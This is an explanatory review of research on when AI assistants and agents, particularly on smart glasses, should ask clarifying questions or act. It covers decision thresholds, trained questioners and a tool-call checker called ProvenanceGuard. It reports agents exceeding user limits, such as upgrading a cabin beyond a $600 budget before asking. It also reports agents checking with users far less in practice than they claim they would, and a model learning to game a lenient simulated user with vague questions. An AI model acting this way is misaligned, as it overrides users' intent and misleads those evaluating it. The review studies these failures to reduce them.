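Before each action, Matsnev had agents rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing), and then separately rate their confidence in the action. An agent had to ask if its incompleteness rating was 0.5 or higher. To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks on the shopping site and in the simulated household, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about one of these received the full request.

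The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when an agent asks about incomplete requests but not complete ones. Across five language models, separating the two doubts raised the average from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with agents that gave only one confidence figure. The improvement is large, but the final scores are poor. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would score 0.67. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests even with the new method.

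Matsnev also reports that agents became slightly worse at the tasks themselves. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and in some of the failures the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete. A drop that small may be due to chance, but individual models changed more. DeepSeek's success on the modified household tasks fell from 54% to 23%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 65% to 69%. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to separate the two doubts instead of relying on prompts.

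### How often assistants ask

Most assistants receive no explicit threshold, so whether they ask depends largely on habits learned in training. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied these habits in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected 176 cases in which a researcher had added missing information to a query after an unsatisfactory answer. The missing details were mostly the scope of the question, the precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks.

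The table shows what the agents did after every such detail was removed from a query. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26% to 65%. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, the report focused on patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved.

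As a compromise, an agent can state its assumption so that the user can correct it. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice a gap when it is serious, and such queries are harder to answer well either way. Stating an assumption also didn't improve the score, since nobody replied to correct it. At the kitchen table, "I'm assuming you want to pay this" would help only if the wearer had time to object before the payment went through.

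The agents may have asked so rarely partly because their instructions did not include a warning that queries could be incomplete. The tools available for asking may also matter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that Claude Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs under one control program and 44.5% under another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The choice of model mattered most, but one small OpenAI model asked three times as often under OpenAI's own program as under an independent one. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to the dedicated tool for asking the user in OpenAI's program.

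Models can also recognise that a request is ambiguous without asking what it means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. A similar effect would be a problem in a wearable assistant, because its camera and long memory supply plenty of relevant material that does not settle what the wearer wants.

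Newer models show a similar gap. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on short scenarios about files, purchases, messages and the like. The models first judged whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user. They were then given 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten checked with the user less often during the tasks than they had said an agent should, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the difference may be harmless, because the tasks did not show the models the proposed action and they could have chosen a safer one. But a developer who tests an assistant only by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it checks with the user.

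Pochampally also changed one feature of a scenario at a time, which shows whether models respond to stakes as the action threshold requires. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. About half of these scenario pairs accidentally differed in some other way too. In the other pairs, raising the stakes reduced how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by 100 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol by only 12. Each feature appeared in only three kinds of situation, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

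Three of the models were also at least 97% accurate on tests where a written policy determined the right decision. A plain rule such as "always ask before paying" may therefore be more dependable than relying on a model's own assessment of the stakes.

### Interrupting someone who wears the device all day

So far the cost of a question, *c*, has been fixed, but it depends on when and how the assistant asks. A card at the edge of the lens takes only a glance to read. A voice in the ear during a conversation is much more disruptive, but glasses without a display may have no other way to ask. With *c* at 0.1, the assistant should pay without asking only above a probability of 0.99, and photograph without asking only above 0.92. With *c* at 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.91 for paying and 0.25 for photographing.

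The assistant would then act on weaker evidence when the wearer is busy, which is also when they are least likely to notice a mistake. Horvitz's analysis partly corrects for this, because it treats an unwanted action as more harmful when the user is absorbed in something else. If a wrong payment means a loss of 19 instead of 9 when the wearer is busy, the threshold at *c* = 0.9 goes back up to 0.955. Horvitz also thought that unwanted help does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of what the user is looking at. Glasses have a small display, so by the same reasoning their threshold should be higher.

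Waiting is often the better choice. If the bill is due in two weeks, the assistant can ask after dinner, when a question subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome and the delay perhaps another 0.05. Asking later is then worth 0.85, compared with 0.1 for interrupting now, and paying straight away makes sense only if the probability that the user wants the bill paid is above 0.985. LookOut also timed its offers. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before opening the calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages up to a point, and delayed the offer accordingly. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a period that depended on the estimated probability that the user was interested.

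Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a fuller account of waiting. Their model is about office work and not wearables, but it usefully splits the cost of a question into the interruption from the notification, the time it takes to answer, and the delay to the task. An agent can also search existing records for the answer, and if it finds one it can withdraw the question, so that the person has suffered only the notification. If *h* is the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability:

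*q*(*k*) = *h*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *h* + *h*(1 − α)ᵏ]

Suppose the assistant knows that the wearer wants to pay but not from which account. There is a 0.8 probability that past payments show the account, and if they do, each search has an even chance of finding it. The first search then succeeds with probability 0.40. The probability that the next search succeeds falls to 0.33 after one failure, 0.25 after two and 0.17 after three. At some point another search is no longer worth the time, and the assistant should ask.

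An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The assistant could ask about the account, then read the amount and recipient from the bill while it waits. When several tasks need the same person's attention, Wang and colleagues proved that no method that ranks each question by its own task alone is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average penalty was 18–31% lower than those of three common rules. It assumes that the agents know all these probabilities and that people always answer correctly. It also assumes that the tenth notification of the day is no more annoying than the first, which seems unlikely for a device worn on the face.

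Many of those notifications would follow gestures that meant nothing. In the earlier wristband example, a reported pinch had a 0.49 probability of being real. Asking is better than doing nothing only when that probability is above *c*/*G*, so if *c* is 0.5, the question is not quite worth asking. If *c* is 0.1, the assistant should ask, but the wearer will still see about ten pointless cards a day, one for each false pinch.

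Answering with a nod or a pinch takes little effort, but the user can only accept or refuse. Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain "yes", which settled 97.5% of simple requests for permission but worked far less reliably when a question also asked for a missing detail. Wording a question so that a short answer settles it is a separate problem.

The device may also misread the answer, as the Echo did in 2018 when it mistook background conversation for confirmation. If it reads the answer correctly with probability *r*, and acts wrongly otherwise, asking is worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L* − *c*. For the payment, with *c* at 0.5, asking is worth 0.4 when *r* is 0.99 and zero when *r* is 0.95, which is no better than doing nothing.

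## Choosing the question and training models to ask it

Once an assistant has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. The calculations so far assumed that one question would reveal exactly what the wearer wants. But a wearer who can only nod or pinch is limited to yes-or-no answers, so one question often leaves some doubt, and how much that doubt matters depends on which question the assistant asks.

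### Information gain and the value of an answer

After the weak gesture over the bill, the assistant gave paying a probability of 1/2, photographing 1/3, setting a reminder 1/8 and reading aloud 1/24. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in such a set of probabilities in bits:

*H*(*W*) = −Σ *P*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here it is about 1.59 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces the entropy:

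*IG*(*q*) = *H*(*W*) − Σₐ *P*(*a*) *H*(*W* | *a*)

The sum covers each possible answer *a*. If the wearer always answers a yes-or-no question correctly, the gain is highest when both answers are equally likely. Asking "Pay it?" therefore gains one bit, and asking "Keep a copy?" gains about 0.92 bits.

The *expected value of an answer* measures how much better the assistant can act once it has the answer. *Value of Information* (2026) defines it as the difference between two expected utilities:

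*V*(*q*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) maxₓ *U*(*x* | *a*) − maxₓ *U*(*x*)

*U*(*x*) is the expected value of action *x* now, and *U*(*x* | *a*) is its expected value after answer *a*. The assistant should ask the question with the highest *V*, if that *V* exceeds the cost of asking. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive value unless it changes the assistant's beliefs, what it is authorized to do, or the value of its later actions.

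For the bill, the right action scores 1, a wrong payment scores -9 and a wrong photograph scores -0.2. Suppose a wrong reminder also scores -0.2. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to take a photograph, with an expected score of 0.2. The table shows the expected score after one error-free answer, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of the best action afterwards | Value of the answer |
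|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay it?" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Keep a copy?" | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| "Set a reminder?" | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| "Read it aloud?" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

"Keep a copy?" gains almost as much information as "Pay it?" but has a quarter of the value. If the wearer says no to a copy, the probability that they want to pay rises only to 3/4, which is far too low for the assistant to pay. "Keep a copy?" gains much more information than "Set a reminder?" but is worth no more, because after either question the assistant gets the action right if the wearer wanted a photograph or a reminder, and it never pays.

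If asking a question subtracts 0.5, only "Pay it?" is worth asking. Asking it leaves 0.3, while taking the photograph straight away gives 0.2. No answer could add more than 0.8, the gap between the current best action and certain success. This gap is the *expected regret* of acting now, which *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses to explain when people ask instead of acting.

The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose photographing has a probability of 0.5, paying 0.3, a reminder 0.15 and reading aloud 0.05, and the assistant has time for one question. "Keep a copy?" gains 1 bit and "Pay it?" only 0.88, but "Pay it?" leads to an outcome worth 0.76, compared with 0.58 for "Keep a copy?" The rankings differ because a wrong payment is much worse than the other mistakes.

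An answer can also be informative without affecting the agent's choice. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about the traveller, but only a question about the arrival deadline helps the agent choose.

### When one question is enough

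If the wearer says no to "Pay it?", the probability that they want a photograph of it rises to 2/3, that they want a reminder to 1/4, and that they want it read aloud to 1/12. Because 2/3 is above the 0.58 threshold for photographing, the assistant should take the photograph without asking again. An assistant that always asked until it was certain would need 1.67 yes-or-no questions on average, even if it asked them in the best order.

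That result depends on reading the answer correctly. If the device misreads 5% of nods and head shakes, an apparent "yes" raises the probability of paying only to 0.95, the payment threshold, where paying is worth no more than asking again. An apparent "no" still justifies a photograph, but asking by nod now has a net value of only 0.03, less than the 0.2 from taking the photograph without asking.

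Information gain is a poor indicator of this problem. The answer still conveys 0.71 bits, 29% less than before, but its value falls by 45%, from 0.60 to 0.33. If the device misread only 1% of answers, asking would be worth about 0.25 and would again be the best choice. When a wrong action would have serious consequences, the user therefore needs a more reliable way to answer than this nod.

### Acting first and accepting a correction

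An assistant can also learn what the wearer wants by acting and seeing whether they object. Suppose it photographs the bill, and wearers who wanted something else correct it. Making a correction takes 0.5 off the value of the outcome, as answering a question does. The third of wearers who wanted the photograph do nothing and get the full value of 1. For the others, the outcome is worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.5, or 0.3. The average is 0.53, slightly better than the 0.5 from asking everyone an error-free question. The same approach would be far riskier with a payment.

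*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison. A language model lists the user's possible intentions in words and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good the best action would then be. It also simulates the corrections the user might make if REVOIR acted immediately. It then asks or acts, depending on which has the higher value after penalties are subtracted.

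REVOIR needs no training. On ADAPT, a test of planning household tasks around a person's preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an agent that always asked. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first when users could easily correct an answer. Standard reasoning models did not adapt this way and asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

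Language models played the users in these tests. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, which made the tests more realistic, but a real wearer may not notice an unwanted photograph or bother to correct the mistake. Simulating several answers to several questions also takes many model calls, and the resulting delay could be a problem on glasses.

### Rewarding informative questions

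Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to produce useful questions directly. The model tries several outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward largely determines which questions the model learns to ask.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded questions that yielded information about the user's goal. The researchers used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent looks up and changes records while a language model plays the customer. After each of the agent's tool calls, a small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, either asked the customer a question or did nothing. The reward was zero for doing nothing. For a question, it was the increase, after the customer's answer, in the average log-probability that the small model assigned to a written version of the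 customer's full goal.

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because the reply repeated known facts, while asking how the customer wanted to pay scored 0.65 because the reply contained the gift card's identification number.

Deng and colleagues trained the model on 500 retail interactions and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success across five agents was 23.6% without questions and 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success was 23.0%. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model rated highly. For one agent, this worked as well as the information reward on retail tasks, but success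 on airline tasks was only 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information reward.

The benefit of questions is hard to measure when success rates are this low. When the same agent received the full goal at the start, its average success rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. The trained questioner raised it to 17.8%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Asking only after a tool call would also be dangerous when the call makes a payment. In one case, the agent upgraded a customer's cabin before the questioner asked what the customer's $600 limit covered.

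Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a similar reward in their CIGAsk method. It calculates how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and rewards the model for the difference in log-probability. A frozen copy of the model computes these probabilities, so the standard stays fixed during training. When the model in training computed them itself, its final score on the main test fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

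That reward applies only when the model has asked something, so CIGAsk adds another reward to teach it when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for not asking about a clear query. CIGAsk also rewards the accuracy of the final answer.

The main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables and text. One query asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table covered both 2018 and 2019. A model that relied on prompting asked for more context, got the same query back and answered incorrectly. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. Across the test, a model with seven billion parameters scored 0.312 when it answered directly, 0.581 after training on example conversations and 0.795 after CIGAsk training.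 Training on example conversations led the model to never ask clarifying questions.

This model asked a clarifying question for about 87% of ambiguous queries, but also for about 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of PACIFIC queries are ambiguous, so at these rates around six in ten of its questions were unnecessary, which would be especially annoying on a device worn all day. Gemma-2-9B, another model trained the same way, asked one for about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, which would make about one in six of its questions unnecessary. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

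### Rewarding better outcomes

An informative question is still unnecessary if the agent would have succeeded without it. Huang and colleagues' method, CLEAT, tests for this by running the agent from the same situation several times. In some runs the agent continues on its own, and in others it first gets the answer to a chosen question. The question's value is the difference in average task score between the two groups of runs.

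CLEAT chooses a question it predicts will be useful, then usually runs two continuations without it, two with it, and one with a different question. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict each question's value from the results, and the agent learns from the same results. CLEAT then repeats the comparison with the updated agent, because a question's value changes during training. A better agent may make more use of an answer or no longer need it. After training, the agent asks a question whenever the controller predicts that its value is above zero.

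Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with Qwen3-4B in ten settings, including travel planning, customer service and questions with missing information, and it had the highest average score in all ten. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 43.8% for Deng and colleagues' information reward. Some of its other leads were too small to be good evidence that CLEAT is better. On telephone-company support, for example, it scored 24.9% and the next best method 24.2%, while each method's results varied by about two or three points between runs.

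A more controlled comparison changed only how CLEAT selected questions to try during training. Selecting them by information gain instead of predicted value reduced success on airline tasks from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% CLEAT achieved with neither kind of guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. On travel planning, the two selection methods differed by only 2.7 points.

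CLEAT can still teach an assistant to interrupt the wearer for a tiny expected benefit, because it penalizes questions only if the benchmark sets a penalty. Developers could subtract a penalty for each interruption, but they would first need to measure how much interruptions bother people. Training also requires repeating the same moment with the same user goal, which is easy in a simulation but hardly possible with a live wearer.

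### Questions people cannot answer

Asking for the right missing information doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. A wearer can probably say whether a payment should come from the joint account, but probably doesn't remember the electricity company's bank details.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with software bug reports. When they removed different kinds of information from the reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error information seemed to matter most, though the estimates for the different kinds overlapped. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. A request for the stack trace, the program's record of where it failed, was answerable, but a question about the order in which internal components ran was not.

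They used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on 3,000 examples, then on 1,000 more reports using a four-part reward. The first part checks that the report does not already contain the answers, because otherwise the model could score well by asking for facts it had been given. The second penalises generic or repetitive questions, the third measures how many are answerable, and the fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that most affect success. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward from later ones.

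The researchers then tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with the same coding agent doing the repairs each time.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

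CLARITI led GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two were about equally successful. CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, which is the clearer improvement. Newer general models may ask better questions than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

Removing the answerability reward eliminated most of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Even with the full reward, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5. The complete report is also an imperfect substitute for what a person knows, since the person who wrote it may have forgotten some of it or know things it leaves out.

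Experiments with people also show that bad questions can be worse than none. In a large user study of web search, reported by Jie Zou and colleagues in 2023, good clarifying questions improved people's performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones made both worse.

### Simulated users

All four training methods used simulated users that had access to the complete goal or the missing information. A real wearer may not yet have decided what they want, so they may not be able to answer even a well-chosen question right away.

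Training with a helpful simulator can also give a model bad habits. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated customer answered vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal, so the model learned to keep asking whether there was anything else the customer wanted. The researchers then used a stricter customer that gave useful information only in response to specific questions. This removed the incentive to be vague, but the stricter customer's goal was still fully defined.

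In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then tested 31 language models in the same role. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and expressed less uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting as people would. These differences made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

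The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The gap may be larger for an assistant on glasses, because the people in this study were also following written goals.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points across simulators. The study included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and simulators matched people least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Testing only with simulators could therefore hide problems that affect these users.

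Deng and colleagues compared agents with and without questions using the same kind of simulated customer, so a nine-point variation does not by itself cancel their gain of 3.7 points. But the variation makes it uncertain whether a gain of that size would carry over to people.

Li and colleagues tested how much CIGAsk depended on its simulator by replacing GPT-4o with smaller models. The result barely changed with a seven-billion-parameter simulator, from 0.795 to 0.783, but fell to 0.677 with a three-billion-parameter one. In eight ambiguous cases, the smaller of these two simulators gave a reply that matched the intended meaning only once, while the larger did so every time. CIGAsk can therefore use a smaller simulator as long as it answers correctly, but a distracted wearer may not answer correctly.

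### Asking with little or no screen

The training experiments also used only text, so they did not test whether someone could answer with a nod or whether a camera had found the right object. But calculating a question's value does not depend on text. CLEAT chooses what information to seek separately from how to word the question, so a version for glasses could in principle ask for the same information through speech, a card or an outline around an object.

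Yes-or-no questions suit nods and pinches, but adding detail to them makes a "no" harder to interpret. "Pay $84.20 from the joint account today?" makes "yes" more useful than "Pay it?" does, because it settles the details. But "no" could mean the wrong account, the wrong date or no payment at all. If four-fifths of the wearers who want to pay would accept those details, the probability that the wearer wants a photograph after a "no" is 0.56, just below the threshold for taking one. After a "no" to the shorter question, it was 2/3.

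A display can list all four actions at once. The wearer's choice from the list settles which one they want, so showing the list is better than asking "Pay it?" if it adds no more than 0.2 to the burden on the wearer. Reading the list aloud takes longer and requires the wearer to remember the options. Without a display, asking about the payment first may be better, since that answer matters most.

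If the software is unsure which object the wearer means, a display can outline the bill and let the wearer accept or reject the outline. Speech is less precise, as the snack-bag example showed. Asking "The electricity bill or the water bill?" at least tells the wearer which difference to check, but it doesn't show whether the software has selected the whole page.

The assistant could also announce a default, such as "I'll save a copy unless you say no", and treat silence as acceptance. This requires the least effort from the wearer, but they may stay silent because they didn't hear, are talking to someone, or don't know how to object in time.

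Suppose 95% of wearers who want to pay stay silent after such an announcement, and so do 40% of those who don't want to pay, mostly because they missed it. Silence then raises the probability that the wearer wants to pay from 0.5 to only 0.70. To reach the payment threshold of 0.95, silence would have to be 19 times as likely from someone who wants to pay as from someone who doesn't. The assistant can take the photograph without such evidence, because taking it was already better than doing nothing.

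People often leave a default in place even when they have seen it. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, but when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, so the default determined the outcome for about four people in ten. The choice was hypothetical and did not involve wearable devices, but the participants had at least read the question, which a silent wearer may not have heard.

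Horvitz's LookOut avoided this problem by not treating silence as consent.

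## Checking and limiting an action before it is taken

Even an assistant that chooses its questions well will sometimes be confident in a wrong guess and act without asking. If it tries to make a payment, for example, something outside its own reasoning can stop it. A second program can check whether the evidence supports the payment, or the wearer can confirm it on a card. The assistant can also leave the payment as a draft, hold it for a few days, or choose an action that the wearer can easily undo. The bank or the assistant's developer can set a fixed limit, such as a rule that a pinch alone cannot move money out of an account.

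### ProvenanceGuard

The *provenance* of an action is the record of where each part of it came from. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses provenance to catch actions based on a misunderstanding of the user. Its system, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts each *tool call*, a command an agent uses to send an email or move money, for example. It lets through calls that only look something up. It compares every other call with the user's request, the documentation of the available tools, and the agent's actions so far. The call then has to pass three tests.

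The *tool test* checks whether the agent has picked a suitable tool. If a user tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money is the wrong one. Agents usually write a plan that names the subtask behind each tool call, and a language model judges from the tool's documentation whether it suits that subtask.

The *argument test* checks where the values in an agent's call came from. A model first sets aside arguments that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Every other value must follow from the request or from the result of an earlier call, though it need not appear there word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, but a transfer of $300 fails if the user asked for $30.

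The *uniqueness test* checks whether a different action would also have passed the other two tests. If so, the request does not determine which action to take, and ProvenanceGuard blocks the call so that the agent can check with the user. For example, an agent told only to "handle" a payment request might pay it, but declining it would fit the instruction equally well. The model that runs this test does not see the proposed action, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice.

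Suppose the wearer pinches over the electricity bill with an empty lens, and the assistant proposes to pay $84.20 from the joint account. The recipient and the amount come from the bill, but the account comes from neither the bill nor the gesture, so the payment fails the argument test unless past payments count as evidence. She et al. note that developers could add long-term memory to the evidence. But a value can be traced to evidence that is out of date, so a payment from an account the wearer no longer uses for bills would then pass the test.

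Relying on the agent's plan is a more serious weakness. If the assistant has wrongly concluded that the wearer wants to pay, the payment tool fits its plan. She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be justified by the plan and still be wrong because the plan is wrong. Their formal definition of uniqueness has a similar gap, since it compares only actions that serve the same subtask. Photographing the bill is compared with paying it if the subtask is "deal with the bill", but not if it is "pay the bill", so the wording of the plan could decide whether the payment goes through.

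### How well the tests work

She and colleagues ran the system on *traces*, logs of the steps an agent took on a task. For one set, they chose requests from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, most of which lacked necessary information. GPT-5 attempted these tasks, and two of the researchers labelled 148 of the traces misaligned and 34 aligned. The other set came from WorkBench, where GPT-4 had attempted office tasks with known solutions. In 62 of those traces, the agent made a change the solution did not call for, and in 326 it completed all or part of the task without such a change.

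Eleven language models then acted as the checker, each in three ways. In the first and simplest, the model judged in one step whether an action was misaligned. In the second, a single prompt told the model to consider provenance. The third used the full ProvenanceGuard, which has separate stages. The table gives averages across the eleven models.

| | Direct judgement | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
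|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The improvement is largest on Agent-SafetyBench, where the usual error is acting on an incomplete request, which is also the most likely error after a pinch gesture. Much of the gain comes simply from asking about provenance, since the single prompt already cuts missed cases by two-thirds. Splitting the work into stages matters more for avoiding needless interruptions on WorkBench.

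The WorkBench averages combine very different results for different models. GPT-4.1 missed 64.8% of misaligned traces when it judged directly and 15.5% with ProvenanceGuard. The miss rate rose for GPT-5, from 2.3% to 7.4%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 13.1% to 19.5%, though chance could explain either rise. GPT-5 missed so few when judging directly partly because it flagged so many traces, including 45.2% of the successful ones. With ProvenanceGuard, it flagged only 13.2% of the successful traces. For a strong model, the main benefit of ProvenanceGuard on ordinary tasks may be fewer interruptions, with a few more missed errors.

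Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high if most tasks would have gone well. If one task in ten would go wrong and the WorkBench averages hold, then out of 100 tasks ProvenanceGuard would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and twelve of the ninety good ones, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Asking the user may still be right in some of those twelve cases, because an agent can complete an underspecified task through a lucky guess.

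There is less evidence on needless interruptions for Agent-SafetyBench, which had only 34 aligned traces. The difference between 10.9% and 14.5% is about one trace, and She and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the lack of a significant increase. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them after seeing each proposed call. A plan inferred from a call is likely to fit it, which probably made the tool test easier to pass than it would be in actual use.

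ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents on the four commercial models whose cost She and colleagues measured. It took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds with a small Qwen model on one graphics card. A three-second delay is harmless before a payment but would be irritating before a light comes on.

### When an instruction has several readings

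The uniqueness test counts the possible readings of a request but ignores how likely each one is. That works for typed requests, many of which have one sensible reading. A pinch over a bill nearly always has several, so a strict version of the test would block almost everything the assistant proposed. It would treat a 0.99 probability that the user wants to pay the same as a 0.5 probability. It would also block the photograph, although an unwanted photograph does so little harm that a probability of 0.58 was enough to justify taking one.

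A language model decides which alternatives are plausible enough to count. It does not count every conceivable one, or ProvenanceGuard would have stopped far more than 14.5% of the aligned traces. Developers could set this important cutoff themselves by tying it to the action threshold. With the thresholds from the kitchen example, a payment would pass only if all the other readings together had a probability below 5%, while a photograph would pass if they stayed below 42%. But the test would then depend on the assistant's probabilities, which are often too high, and lose some of its independence.

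Another option is to keep the strict test but exempt actions that are easy to reverse. ProvenanceGuard already exempts calls that only read information, so this would extend an existing filter. The strict test would still apply to payments, where forcing a confirmation is usually the right outcome. Once the wearer has approved a card showing the recipient, amount, account and date, the request is unambiguous. The argument test can then confirm that the payment matches the card, which is the kind of check it is best suited to.

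### Accepting a suggestion with a nod

Confirming an action can take little effort. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li et al., 2025) describes a prototype headset assistant from Google and the University of Maryland that offers help before the wearer asks and lets them accept it discreetly. A vision-language model interprets the headset's camera image, and an audio classifier measures the noise. A language model then proposes an action and chooses whether to present it as a yes-or-no question, a list of three options or an icon, and whether to use sound, the display or both. The system also chooses which replies to accept, so someone with wet hands in a kitchen might nod, while someone in a noisy gym might look at an icon.

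To find out what people wanted, the researchers first collected 960 responses from 40 people about everyday situations. When people wanted help, they preferred a list 42% of the time, a yes-or-no question 36% and an icon 22%. Lists were more popular in unfamiliar places, yes-or-no questions when people were in a hurry, and icons when they were with others. These results suggest showing a list the first time someone pinches over a bill, and perhaps asking a yes-or-no question by the tenth time.

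Ten people compared the Sensible Agent prototype with a voice assistant in scenes such as ordering from a menu, visiting a museum and cooking. They rated mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 for Sensible Agent and 65.0 for the voice assistant, and effort at 20.3 and 67.2. They also preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 out of 7 against 3.8 for the voice assistant. Ratings of general usability did not differ significantly. Interactions took longer with Sensible Agent, at 28.5 seconds each against 16.4, because the wearer had to take in a suggestion before accepting it. In Google's summary of the work, Du and Lee (2025) take the strong preference as a sign that people found the delay acceptable.

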